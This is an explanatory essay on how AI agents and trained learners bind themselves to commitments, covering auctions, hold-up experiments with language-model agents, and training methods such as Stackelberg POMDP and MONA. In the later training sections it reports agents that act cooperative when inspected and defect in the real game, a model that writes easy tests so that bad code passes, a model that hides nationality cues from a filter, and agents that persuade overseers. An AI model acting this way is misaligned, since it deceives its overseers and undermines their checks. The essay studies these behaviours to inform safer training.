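A seller's commitment problem is easiest to see with a single buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A reserve of 5 sells the item half the time and earns 2.5 on average, more than any other reserve. But if the item does not sell, the seller, knowing that the buyer values it at less than 5, would like to offer it again at a lower price. A buyer with a value of 6 can foresee this and may wait for the lower price instead of paying 5.

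McAfee and Vincent give the example of Christie's wine auctions in Chicago, where the same rare bottles seemed to return again and again. They worked out what happens when the seller can always re-offer an unsold item after a delay. Their formulas give these results for the single buyer, with both sides discounting once per auction:

| Discount factor | Opening reserve | Seller's average revenue |
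|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.14 | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a seller that could bind itself never to re-offer the item would gain 1.3. A patient seller facing one buyer can sometimes keep prices high without binding itself, because any price cut would lead the buyer to expect low prices from then on. This deters only a seller that cares about later revenue.

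Competition makes the commitment less valuable. With two such buyers in a second-price auction, the seller earns 3.33 with no reserve and 4.17 with a firm reserve of 5. Brief commitments capture little of this difference. McAfee and Vincent calculated that, at an annual interest rate of 5%, a seller that can keep an unsold item off the market for a year at a time gets at most 10% of the extra revenue from a full commitment. With five bidders it gets 4%.

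### When the horizon does the work of a binding

An agent whose horizon ends when the auction closes does not count revenue from later sales, so it has no reason to re-offer the item. If nobody else will re-offer it either, and the buyer knows this, the agent can set a reserve of 5 and earn the full 2.5. The value of commitment is then zero, because the agent's short horizon already gives it everything a binding commitment would.

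A slightly longer horizon weakens this effect but does not remove it, because the last auction before the horizon is still a credible final offer. Suppose the agent has time for two auctions, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. The agent opens with a reserve of about 4.65 and lowers it to 4.23 if the item does not sell. This earns 2.33 on average, compared with 1.20 if it could keep re-offering the item forever.

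The agent's company, however, usually owns the item and can relist it tomorrow. Suppose the company will relist it once, at the price that maximises tomorrow's revenue, and the buyer has a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent still sets a reserve of 5, only a buyer with a value above about 9.1 will pay it, and the agent earns about 0.45. Its best reserve is 2.75, which earns it 1.38. The buyer holds out because the company will be tempted to relist at a lower price, and the agent's short horizon does not reduce that temptation.

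The agent then has a reason to bind its company. If it can list the item under a marketplace rule that visibly prohibits relisting, it can raise the reserve to 5 and gain about 1.12 today. The company gives up the 0.63 it would have expected from tomorrow's sale, but its total revenue over the two days rises from 2.0 to 2.5. The rule benefits both the agent and the company in this case, but the agent would want it even if it cost the company far more tomorrow.

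### Auctioneers who can cheat

A short horizon does not stop an auctioneer from cheating during the auction itself. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder would detect. If someone bids $100 in a second-price auction, the auctioneer can charge $99 and claim that another bidder offered that much. An auction is "credible" if the auctioneer does best by following the rules.

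The extra money arrives when the auction closes, so even an agent that cares only about the current auction wants it. Such an agent would not give up the money to protect its reputation, as a long-lived auction house might.

If bidders trust the auctioneer, the gain from cheating can be large. With two buyers whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and no reserve price, an honest second-price auction earns 3.33 on average. A seller that secretly charges each winner its full bid earns 6.67. But as *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out, bidders who expect this will bid as they would in a first-price auction. Each then bids half its value, and the seller earns 3.33 again. In this simple case, the seller would not raise its average revenue by binding itself to honesty. It would if suspicion kept some bidders away, which the paper considers a real possibility.

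Akbarpour and Li found that the choice of auction format can make a separate binding unnecessary. They considered revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent and similarly distributed. An auction is strategy-proof if bidders never gain by misrepresenting their values, and no auction of this kind can be sealed-bid, credible and strategy-proof at once. A first-price auction is sealed-bid and credible, because the winner knows exactly what it should pay. An ascending auction is strategy-proof, and it is credible because an auctioneer who invents a higher bid risks driving away the last real bidder. The ascending auction is credible only if the reserve is at the revenue-maximising level. With a reserve of zero, the auctioneer in the two-buyer example would gain by inventing bids up to 5.

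*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) argues that a first-price auction can lose its credibility when the auctioneer tells each bidder the reserve price privately, and that announcing it publicly solves the problem. The auctioneer might still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement. In online advertising, where software often bids on behalf of advertisers, *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) models an auctioneer who can announce one reserve and then adjust it for each advertiser after the bids arrive.

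Cryptography offers another solution. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) describes an earlier design by Ferreira and Weinberg in which each bidder submits a deposit and a concealed bid that cannot be changed, then later reveals the bid. An auctioneer who plants fake bids must therefore risk deposits too. For many common distributions of bidders' values, a deposit equal to the best reserve price is enough to remove any incentive to cheat. The auctioneer would lose the money during the auction, so the penalty also deters a short-horizon agent. Schlegel and Sun suggest that an auctioneer could instead prove that it has forgotten the losing bids.

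A dishonest auctioneer can also exploit the bidder that bound itself to 7.5. Once the rival has stayed out, the auctioneer can invent a bid of 7.49, and the agent pays that for an item worth 6. Switching to an ascending auction would not help, because the auctioneer there is deterred by the risk that the bidder will drop out, and this agent has visibly given up the option of dropping out before 7.5. An honest seller could get a similar price openly by setting the reserve at 7.5 after seeing the binding. Before binding itself, the agent therefore needs the seller to be committed to a low reserve and to reporting bids truthfully.

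## Agentic tasks with a counterparty that reacts

Bidders in an auction can only bind themselves in ways that the rules allow. A tool-using agent, a language model that can send messages, sign forms and make payments through software, has more ways to bind itself. When it buys something for its company, it could sign a contract, accept a spending limit that it cannot lift, hand the negotiation to a sub-agent with fixed instructions, or put a deposit in escrow, an account whose holder releases the money only under conditions set in advance.

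### What binds a software agent

| Device | Who enforces it | What the counterparty can check | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | A court, an arbitrator, or a program that carries out the terms | The text, and whether the agent may sign for its company | Until it expires or everyone who signed agrees to change it |
| Escrow deposit | The escrow holder | The amount and the conditions for paying it out | Until the holder pays it out or returns it |
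| Spending limit | The company's bank or payment system | Only what the bank or payment system discloses | Until the company lifts it |
| Sub-agent with fixed instructions | Whoever runs the sub-agent | The instructions or code, and whether the sub-agent still uses them | Until the sub-agent finishes or someone replaces it |

A contract between the agent and its supplier works better for a promise than for a threat. The supplier has good reason to enforce the agent's promise to pay 70 on delivery, but it will gladly release the agent from a commitment never to pay more than 70.

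A deposit that the agent loses if it settles for less than 7 has a similar weakness. If the supplier receives the forfeited deposit, it can insist on an even split and offer to return the money. Both sides would prefer this to no deal, so the deposit binds the agent only if the money would go to someone else.

A spending limit helps a buyer hold the price down, but it can't reassure a seller that the buyer will pay. A limit on each payment is useless if the agent can pay in two instalments.

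The Center on Long-Term Risk gives sub-agents "bound to auditable instructions" as an example of a credible commitment that powerful AIs might be able to make. A related idea is Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), in which agents commit to source code and read each other's programs before they interact. Schlegel and Sun point out that someone could modify the code after the inspection. A sub-agent that is a language model might also deviate from its instructions even if they stay fixed, for example by accepting 6 when told to refuse anything below 7.

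Checking a commitment device also takes time, so two parties can make incompatible commitments, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. If verifying a sub-agent's instructions takes ten minutes, two companies that launch sub-agents within ten minutes of each other could also lock in incompatible demands.

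### Contracts that language models negotiate

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game in which language models can write contracts that software enforces. Two players cross a small board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing if it doesn't.

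On some boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help. Suppose Red would finish with 70 points and Blue needs one red chip. If Red gives the chip away, it ends up with 65 and Blue with 75, so Red will want something in return. Swapping two blue chips for the red one would give Red 75 and Blue 65, and since the swap is immediate, neither has to trust the other.

Trust matters in another version of the game, where the players promise to pay for each other's later moves. Each payment takes 5 points from the payer, and nothing forces a player to keep its promise once it has received the help it needed.

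Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one format, a judge model lists the squares each player agreed to pay for, both players accept the list, and software transfers the chips. A player that cannot make a promised payment scores zero. In another format, the judge rereads the negotiation at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move. Players can also contract to transfer up to 20 points when they reach the goal. All these contracts last until the end of the game, when the players receive their points, so the commitment, the other player's response and the payoff all fall within one episode.

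Each of six models played the game with a copy of itself. Contracts that the players negotiate themselves can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves, which is encouraging evidence that models can use a binding device. However, a contract in this game requires both players' consent, so the results do not show whether a model would bind only itself to influence the other player's choice.

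An agent might also be able to commit without an outside enforcer. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) considers a player that decides whether to accept a contract and a second player that then either complies or exploits the first. The second player is "resolute", meaning it chooses a plan before the first player decides and then sticks to it. If the first player knows the plan, the second does best by planning to comply, because the first then accepts and both benefit. The first player might learn the plan from the second player's past conduct or, if both are AI agents, by simulating the second player.

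This result does not depend on later punishment, so it also applies to an agent whose horizon ends with the deal. But a short horizon does not ensure that an agent keeps its commitments. An agent that makes its best choice at every point would exploit the counterparty as soon as the counterparty had accepted the contract. A counterparty that could simulate such an agent would foresee this and refuse the contract.

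### The hold-up experiment

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tested how two leading models respond when one side cannot go back on its offer. In a hold-up problem, one party must spend money on a deal before the price is settled, and the other can then take advantage because that money is already spent.

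In their game, a seller can adapt a unit to suit one buyer, and nobody else has any use for the unit. Adapting it costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court can't verify it, so a contract can't make the price depend on it. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer almost nothing and the seller will still accept, since refusing would not recover the $8,000. A seller that foresees this does not adapt the unit.

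The researchers compared five sets of rules, which they call regimes. They took four from a 2011 experiment on people by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz and added the reference price as a control. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which both parties took part and the seller adapted.

| Regime | What happens after the seller's decision | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price, which the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
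| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention 15 as a common price that binds nobody | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Non-renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise there can never be a sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or offer its own price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the three pairings, Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of Sol. Each pairing played 96 scenarios under each of five regimes, for a total of 1,440 games. Half of the scenarios used the amounts above and half used amounts three times as large. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own side's profit and said that the parties would never meet again.

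Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the non-renegotiable option and in none of the other 1,152. Under that option, the buyer will pay 15 only for an adapted unit, so a seller that adapts makes the sale and keeps 7 after the cost of 8. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer does better by letting the option lapse and offering almost nothing. One seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign. The seller would have had no reason to adapt, so the buyer would have paid 15 for a unit worth 10.

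The one difference between the two option regimes is that a buyer with a renegotiable option can decline to pay 15 and still propose a lower price. Removing that possibility raised investment from 0% to 100%. Precommitment relies on this effect. The reply and the payoff both come within the game, and the agents had no later dealings to consider, so the setting is close to what an agent with episode-level myopia would face, although the models may have longer horizons.

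The renegotiable option raised people's investment from 41.5% to 67.2%, even though the buyer remained free to set the price. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to. The option had no effect on the agents, and neither did mentioning 15 as a reference price. A commitment that the bound party can escape may therefore work between people but do nothing between agents like these. The human figures come from 53 to 64 pairs per regime, and people and agents played under different conditions, so the exact differences matter less than the pattern.

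### Checking the agents' reasons

No seller adapted without a firm option, so the main games could not show what buyers would have paid for an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues asked buyers separately, in 768 cases. No buyer offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, or 66 in the scenarios with tripled amounts, so the sellers were right to expect almost nothing.

The instruction to maximise profit might have pushed the agents towards textbook play, so the researchers ran another 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without it. They also stopped requiring sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, a step that might itself have encouraged them to calculate. With or without the instruction, all sellers adapted under the non-renegotiable option and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. However, one of the two versions of the prompt still described the payoffs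 as profit, so the agents could easily have inferred the goal.

The models might also have memorized that options are the standard remedy for hold-up. To test this, the researchers drew new numbers for 32 scenarios and ran 384 games with options and fixed prices. In one scenario, adapting costs 8 and raises the unit's value from 14 to 42, and the option price is 10. The buyer will pay 10 whether or not the seller adapts, so the seller would only lose money by adapting. No seller adapted in the 48 games of this type, although an agent that adapted whenever the option price covered the cost would have.

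In another type of scenario, adapting costs the seller more than the sale price, such as spending 30 to win a sale at 21. Again no seller adapted, but only nine games reached this decision, all with Opus as the seller. Sol always refused to sign these contracts when it was selling. The evidence that the models followed the payoffs is therefore strong for the first type of scenario but weaker for the second.

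Less capable models might not respond so reliably. In a separate test, a buyer chose how much to invest before bargaining with a pricing program. Opus and Sol made the best investment in all 768 of their decisions, investing when they could set the price and not when the program set it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, could have earned an average of 137.0 when it set the price, but fell short by 88.9, mostly because it offered far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. When the prompt explained exactly how the program would respond, Luna's shortfall dropped to 37.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5's dropped from 31.8 to 5.1. An agent needs to predict the other side's reply to know whether a binding is worth its cost, and the smaller models often failed to do this even when they had been given the rules.

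### Would the buyer choose to bind itself?

The non-renegotiable option binds the buyer, but at a price of 15 it leaves the buyer worse off than having no contract. The buyer earns 22 − 15 = 7 with the option, but could earn 10 with no contract by getting an unadapted unit for free. Commitment is therefore worth −3 to the buyer.

The researchers assigned the contracts, and a buyer couldn't refuse one and then bargain freely. Refusing would have left both sides with 0, so every buyer signed. The experiment shows that sellers respond when a buyer is bound by a contract, but not that a buyer would choose to bind itself.

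The buyer would gain if it could bind itself by offering an option at a lower price. At an option price of 11, the buyer still would not pay for an unadapted unit, so the seller has to adapt to make a sale. The seller earns 11 − 8 = 3 and the buyer earns 22 − 11 = 11, which is 1 more than it would get without a contract. No other whole-number price works as well. At 10, the buyer would no longer have a clear reason to refuse an unadapted unit, and at 12 it would earn only the 10 it would get without a contract.

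Some of the scenarios with changed numbers come close to testing a price of 11, which the main games did not test. In 14 of the 32, the higher option price leaves the buyer better off than having no contract would in theory. In one of these, adapting costs 6 and raises the unit's value from 10 to 26, and the option price is 12, so the buyer earns 14 with the option and 10 without it. Sellers adapted in all of these games. A commitment that benefits the buyer can therefore lead the seller to adapt, as the buyer wants, even though the buyers did not choose it over bargaining freely.

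The buyer would also need a way to rule out renegotiation. In the experiment, the rules made a later sale impossible. In an ordinary market, once the seller had adapted and the buyer had let the option lapse, both would prefer a sale at a low price to no sale. If the contract were only between the two of them, they could agree to cancel the clause that prevented this sale. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a non-renegotiable option only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate.

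An escrow deposit might make that possible. The buyer could deposit 12 and forfeit it to a third party if it bought the unit at any price other than 11. Even getting an adapted unit for nothing would save the buyer only 11 and cost it 12, so it would do better to exercise the option. The escrow holder would need to know only the price, not whether the seller had adapted the unit. But it would have to detect secret rebates, because a seller that had already spent the 8 would agree to hand back most of the 11 if the buyer threatened to walk away. The arrangement is worthwhile only if setting it up costs the buyer less than the 1 it gains.

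### When each side believes the other is bound

In the hold-up game, the seller responds to the binding by doing something the buyer wants, but a commitment can also encourage the other side to take advantage. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple two-player games. In some runs, the researchers told each player that the other had signed a binding legal agreement to take a particular action. The researchers chose actions that would together produce a good outcome for both players.

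In scenarios based on Chicken, this raised the share of games in which both players went straight and crashed from 6% to 38%. If a player gets 2 when both swerve and 3 when it goes straight while the other swerves, it does better to go straight when it is sure the other will swerve. Both players received the same assurance, and both often acted on it.

Neither player was really bound, so the crashes do not show what would happen with a working commitment device. If both had been bound to swerve, both would have swerved, and if only one had been, the other could have gone straight without crashing. But the experiment suggests that models will exploit a counterparty that has committed to giving way.

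Telling each player only that the other intended to swerve raised crashes to 26%. Models thus went straight more often when they read about a contract, but a statement of intent alone also had a large effect. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that some models treat announcements as binding and others as cheap talk.

Across all the games, the contract wording raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by only 3 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. A recommendation from a trusted mediator raised it by 31 points. These averages cover six models and four versions of each message. Chicken is a standard example of precommitment because one player can commit to going straight and let the other know. No player in this experiment learned of such a commitment, so the results don't show whether models would swerve when faced with that threat.

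Cobben and colleagues also found that models play a game differently depending on how the prompt presents it. In scenarios based on Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, adding explicit numerical payoffs increased by 7.7 percentage points the share of outcomes in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. It reduced by 10.6 points the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff. The hold-up prompts stated every payoff and the exact order of moves, so agents that have to work out the stakes from emails and product descriptions may respond to a binding less consistently than Opus and Sol did.

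### The missing experiment

Like the negotiation and auction studies, these experiments never let an agent decide whether to pay for a binding. The closest evidence on that choice comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Kirshner and colleagues. According to Yao and colleagues, it found that language models paying someone for work chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often chose bonuses based on trust. Because an enforceable contract binds the payer as well as the worker, this suggests that models may be willing to bind themselves. It leaves open whether they would do so to change a counterparty's reply, and whether the timing of that reply would matter to them.

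Researchers could adapt the hold-up game to test both points. Suppose the buyer starts with a renegotiable option and can pay 0.5 to make it non-renegotiable, and the seller sees whether the buyer has paid. The table shows what the buyer would gain by paying in four versions of the game, assuming neither side discounts. In the last version, both the price and the unit's value count only after the buyer's horizon.

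| Option price | When the seller decides whether to adapt | When the buyer's payoff arrives | Gain from buying the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | After the purchase of the device | Within the horizon | 0.5 |
| 15 | After the purchase of the device | Within the horizon | −3.5 |
| 11 | Before it, and the seller has not adapted | Within the horizon | −10.5 |
| 11 | After the purchase of the device | After the horizon | −0.5 |

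An agent that understands what the device is for should buy it only in the first version. If it also buys at 15, it may just like firm contracts. If it buys after the seller has already decided, it has overlooked that a binding commitment can't change a past choice. It also should not buy the device if the seller can't see it, because the seller would not adapt and the buyer would have given up a unit worth 10.

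Comparing the first and last versions tests the timing condition, and this comparison is the hardest to set up. Researchers can tell a model in its prompt that only profits booked by 6 p.m. count, but following that instruction is different from having a short horizon. They would also need agents trained with rewards only for what happened within the episode.

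## What training teaches an agent about binding itself

Training an agent only on rewards from one episode does not guarantee that it will care only about that episode. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger distinguish the "reward" an agent receives from its training environment from the "utility" it tries to maximise. They also distinguish myopic training, which rewards near-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself thinks only a short way ahead. They write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not ensure it.

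The horizon of an agent's rewards can therefore differ from the agent's own horizon. The first determines which moves training reinforces, and the second determines what the agent chooses in situations that training never covered. A purchasing agent rewarded separately for every step might still develop the goal of buying a cheap part by this evening, and lock its maximum price for that reason.

### Which step gets the credit

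A common way to train agents is the policy gradient. The agent tries different actions, and training raises the probability of those that earned more than average. Let p be the probability that the agent in the split of 10 signs its contract at step 2. If training credits each action with all the later rewards in the episode, signing earns 7 − 1 = 6 and not signing earns 5. The average update to the agent's preference for signing, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is then

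p(1 − p) × (6 − 5) = p(1 − p).

This is positive, so the agent signs more often. If training credits each step only with its own reward, signing earns −1 and not signing earns 0, so the update has the same size but the opposite sign. The last column shows how often an agent signs after 1,000 average updates with a step size of 0.1, if it starts by signing half the time.

| How training credits the step | Signing | Not signing | Average update | Final probability of signing |
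|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later rewards, and the supplier yields | 6 | 5 | p(1 − p) | 99% |
| Only the step's own reward | −1 | 0 | −p(1 − p) | 1% |
| All later rewards, and the supplier never yields | −1 | 5 | −6p(1 − p) | 0.2% |

In the last row, every contract leads to an impasse, so training on the whole episode discourages binding even more than training on single steps does.

Training on whole episodes can teach an agent to bind itself without teaching it when binding works. Signing is still worthwhile only if suppliers yield more than 6/7 of the time, so an agent trained with suppliers that yield 95% of the time will learn to sign. If it then meets suppliers that yield half the time and keeps signing, it will average 2.5 instead of the 5 it could have had by not signing.

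Training also cannot reinforce a move the agent never tries. An agent that initially signs in one episode out of a thousand would need about 10,000 updates to sign half the time, even with a supplier that always yields.

### Learning to use binding offers

Early experiments show that agents trained on one episode at a time can learn to use binding moves and tend to ignore talk. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own value for each item. The agents took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree before the turns ran out, both got nothing.

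The researchers varied how the agents could communicate. A proposal bound its sender because the other agent could accept it and end the game, while a message was a string of arbitrary symbols that didn't commit the sender to anything. Each agent trained on its own reward over 500,000 batches of 128 games, and the researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

With messages alone, the self-interested agents achieved 75% of the best possible joint reward, about the same as the 77% with no communication. They mostly sent one repeated symbol, which carried no information. With both proposals and messages, they achieved 87%. When the researchers instead rewarded both agents for their joint total, the agents achieved 99% with messages alone.

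Cao and colleagues suspected that their self-interested agents ignored messages partly because they couldn't remember earlier games, and so couldn't punish a lie later. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in a 2019 study of social dilemmas.

The agents could also exploit a fixed deadline. When every game lasted exactly ten turns, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn to make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. Cao and colleagues removed this advantage by varying the limit between four and ten turns. A proposal in this game commits its sender to a deal if the other side accepts, but unlike the contract in the split of 10, it does not stop the sender from accepting something worse.

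### Learning to sign contracts

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) gave agents a way to make contracts. In their game, three players start with five chips each and take turns giving one of their own chips to another player or throwing it away. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1. If everyone throws chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who exchange chips can get 1/2 each, but either could take a chip and give nothing back.

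Ordinary learning agents stopped giving chips and ended in a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one player with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give chips, so the agents could learn to cooperate if the response was reliable. The researchers then let players offer contracts that named a partner, what the partner would do and what the player would do in return. If two players made matching offers, the software forced both to carry them out. Two agents with this ability learned to ally against a third agent without it, and consistently shared the prize.

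Agents had much more trouble learning to use contracts when a penalty enforced them. A player that signed had six steps to keep its promise or take a penalty of 1, six times what a player gained from an alliance. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and often broke their contracts, so by the time they could play well enough to keep a promise, they had learned not to sign. Hughes and colleagues solved this by forcing agents to offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents then learned to keep their contracts and eventually to choose useful ones.

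The same thing can happen in the split of 10 if the supplier is learning too. Suppose the supplier accepts the agent's binding demand with probability q. The agent's average update is p(1 − p)(7q − 6), which is negative until q exceeds 6/7. The supplier gains 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, but it learns this only from episodes in which the agent has signed, so its average update is 3pq(1 − q). If the agent starts by signing half the time and both learn at the same rate, signing becomes less common before it recovers:

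| Supplier's initial chance of accepting | Lowest probability that the agent signs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.3% |
| 10% | Less than one in a billion |

In principle, the rate of signing always recovers, because the supplier slowly learns to accept. But an agent that signs less than once in a billion episodes will not sign at all in any realistic training run, so the supplier will not learn to accept.

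Garrido-Merchán points out that developers often treat other agents as part of the environment, which is valid when those agents are fixed but not when they are learning. In the split, signing a contract today also teaches the supplier to accept contracts in later episodes. Training on single episodes gives today's agent no credit for that benefit.

### Putting the counterparty's adjustment inside the episode

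*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by making the counterparty's learning part of each training episode. The method turns a game between a leader and its followers into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for the leader. In a POMDP, a single agent acts step by step without seeing everything about its situation.

Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers repeatedly query what the leader would do in various situations and adapt to its answers. The leader earns nothing until the reward phase, when it plays the game against the adapted followers. Training credits the leader's payoff to both its answers in the response phase and its moves in the game. In the split of 10, a supplier would have time to learn that accepting 3 beats an impasse before the negotiation that counts, so training would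 credit signing with a payoff of 6.

An extended version of the paper, dated October 2026, tests what happens without this credit. In a small game, the leader chooses either action 0 or action 1. The follower sees one sample of what the leader would do, and the leader gains 2 if that sample is 1. The leader then acts for real and loses 1 if it chooses 1. A leader that always chooses 1 therefore gets a total of 1, compared with nothing for a leader that always chooses 0.

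When training credited both the sample and the real move, the leader's average payoff rose from 0.5 to 0.989 over 1,000 updates. When it credited only the real move, the average fell to 0.011. The average updates are p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p) respectively, the same as for signing the contract in the split. The researchers caution that this shows a bias in one learning method and does not prove that every method needs the extra credit.

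This game has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the person will pay him later. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents not to pay. The experiment produced that result when training credited only the payment, but the opposite result when the prediction was a sampled choice that training also credited. An agent might therefore learn to refuse low offers without a binding device if counterparties inspected its choices during training episodes and responded to what they found.

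The leader must also behave the same way when followers query it as when it plays. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a five-round prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. Some leaders received a signal indicating whether a follower was querying them or the real game had begun. All of these leaders learned to show cooperation when queried and then defect in the game, which earned them 0 a round. Leaders without the signal earned −0.8. If an agent can distinguish an inspection from a real negotiation, it may learn in training to fake a commitment.

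Training can also undermine a commitment by counting the leader's rewards while the follower is still adjusting. In another test, the leader could get 2 by holding out for its preferred outcome or 1 by accepting the follower's. The follower took ten practice games to adapt. The leader learned to get 2 in all 25 runs when only the final game counted, but in only five when the practice games counted too. With a penalty of 5 for each failure to coordinate, it never learned to get 2.

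These methods also work in a longer game. Two agents each played their own copy of the arcade game Space Invaders, and the seller received five bullets at random times. It named a price for each, and the buyer named the most it would pay. The seller's game points counted for only a tenth as much as the buyer's, so there were gains from trade. In each version, one agent committed to its five prices or limits in advance. The other had already learned how to respond to such commitments. These are the averages over 25 training runs:

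| Who commits | Price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.656 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Buyer | 0.235 | 1.17 | 2.43 |

Both agents learned to commit to terms that favoured themselves, and the replies and payoffs came within the same game. But the researchers assigned the role of leader and attached no penalty to it, so the agents learned what to commit to, but not whether to commit.

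Training does not always find a good commitment either. In another experiment, a shopping platform learned a rule for which of two sellers to display, and the sellers adjusted their prices to it. On average, the learned rules gave consumers 8.4% more benefit than the best fixed price cap, but five of the 25 runs did worse than the cap. A simple rule chosen by testing a range of options also beat the average of the learned rules.

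### Training on single steps with an overseer's approval

If crediting whole episodes teaches binding, a developer could try to prevent it by judging each step separately, but the agent would then fail to learn other useful moves whose benefits come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, and ignores later rewards. The approval reflects how much the overseer expects the step to help later.

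Under this method, whether the agent learns to sign its contract depends on what the overseer thinks of it. Not signing scores 0 in every row:

| What the overseer expects from signing | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the deal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A deal worth 7 instead of 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same deal, and a loss of 4 next month | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Training therefore reinforces signing only if the overseer's approval exceeds the immediate loss of 1. An overseer can also take into account losses after the episode ends, which ordinary training on whole episodes ignores.

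Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy of at least two steps. Binding has a similar two-step structure, though it may be acceptable. The contract loses 1 on its own, and the demand of 7 fails without the contract.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so bad code received a high reward. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA did not count the code's reward toward the test-writing step.

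The overseer must base its approval on its own prediction, not on what actually follows. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality before deciding on them. In one version, approval of the rewritten text depended on the decision a frozen model then made. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this improved the frozen model's decisions. Similarly, an overseer would bring back the incentive to sign if it ran the negotiation to its end against a simulated supplier and approved whatever raised the price.

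The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method leaves the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent can still gain by making the overseer think a step will turn out well. For example, a purchasing agent could learn to describe its contracts persuasively.

The method does not prevent a strategy that fits inside one step, such as a single marketplace call that sets a price ceiling and completes the purchase. The paper advises developers to use steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. It also describes a version of the method that counts rewards a few steps ahead. In the split, the payment comes four steps after signing, so the agent would not learn to sign if the method counted rewards three steps ahead, but could if it counted four.

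Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. For a purchasing agent, these could include harmless bindings that would save the company money.

### What a model can work out for itself

A capable language model might not need any of this training to see the advantage of binding itself. It could learn how contracts, deposits and ultimatums work from the many texts about them. In the hold-up experiment, Opus and Sol worked out from the prompt how a firm option would change the other side's choice, and a model that can predict that choice has most of what it needs to decide whether to bind itself.

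This objection is serious for any attempt to prevent binding through myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained on single steps can still follow a longer plan, just as a model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph. Their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for such plans, but does not remove plans that come from elsewhere, such as a character the developers have given the model.

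In the loan experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of one reward by mistake, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality in its summaries, but it still did not do so. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, and so rarely tried the behaviour that the reward would have reinforced. If an agent learned a tendency to bind itself in earlier training, that tendency might persist through later training in the same way.

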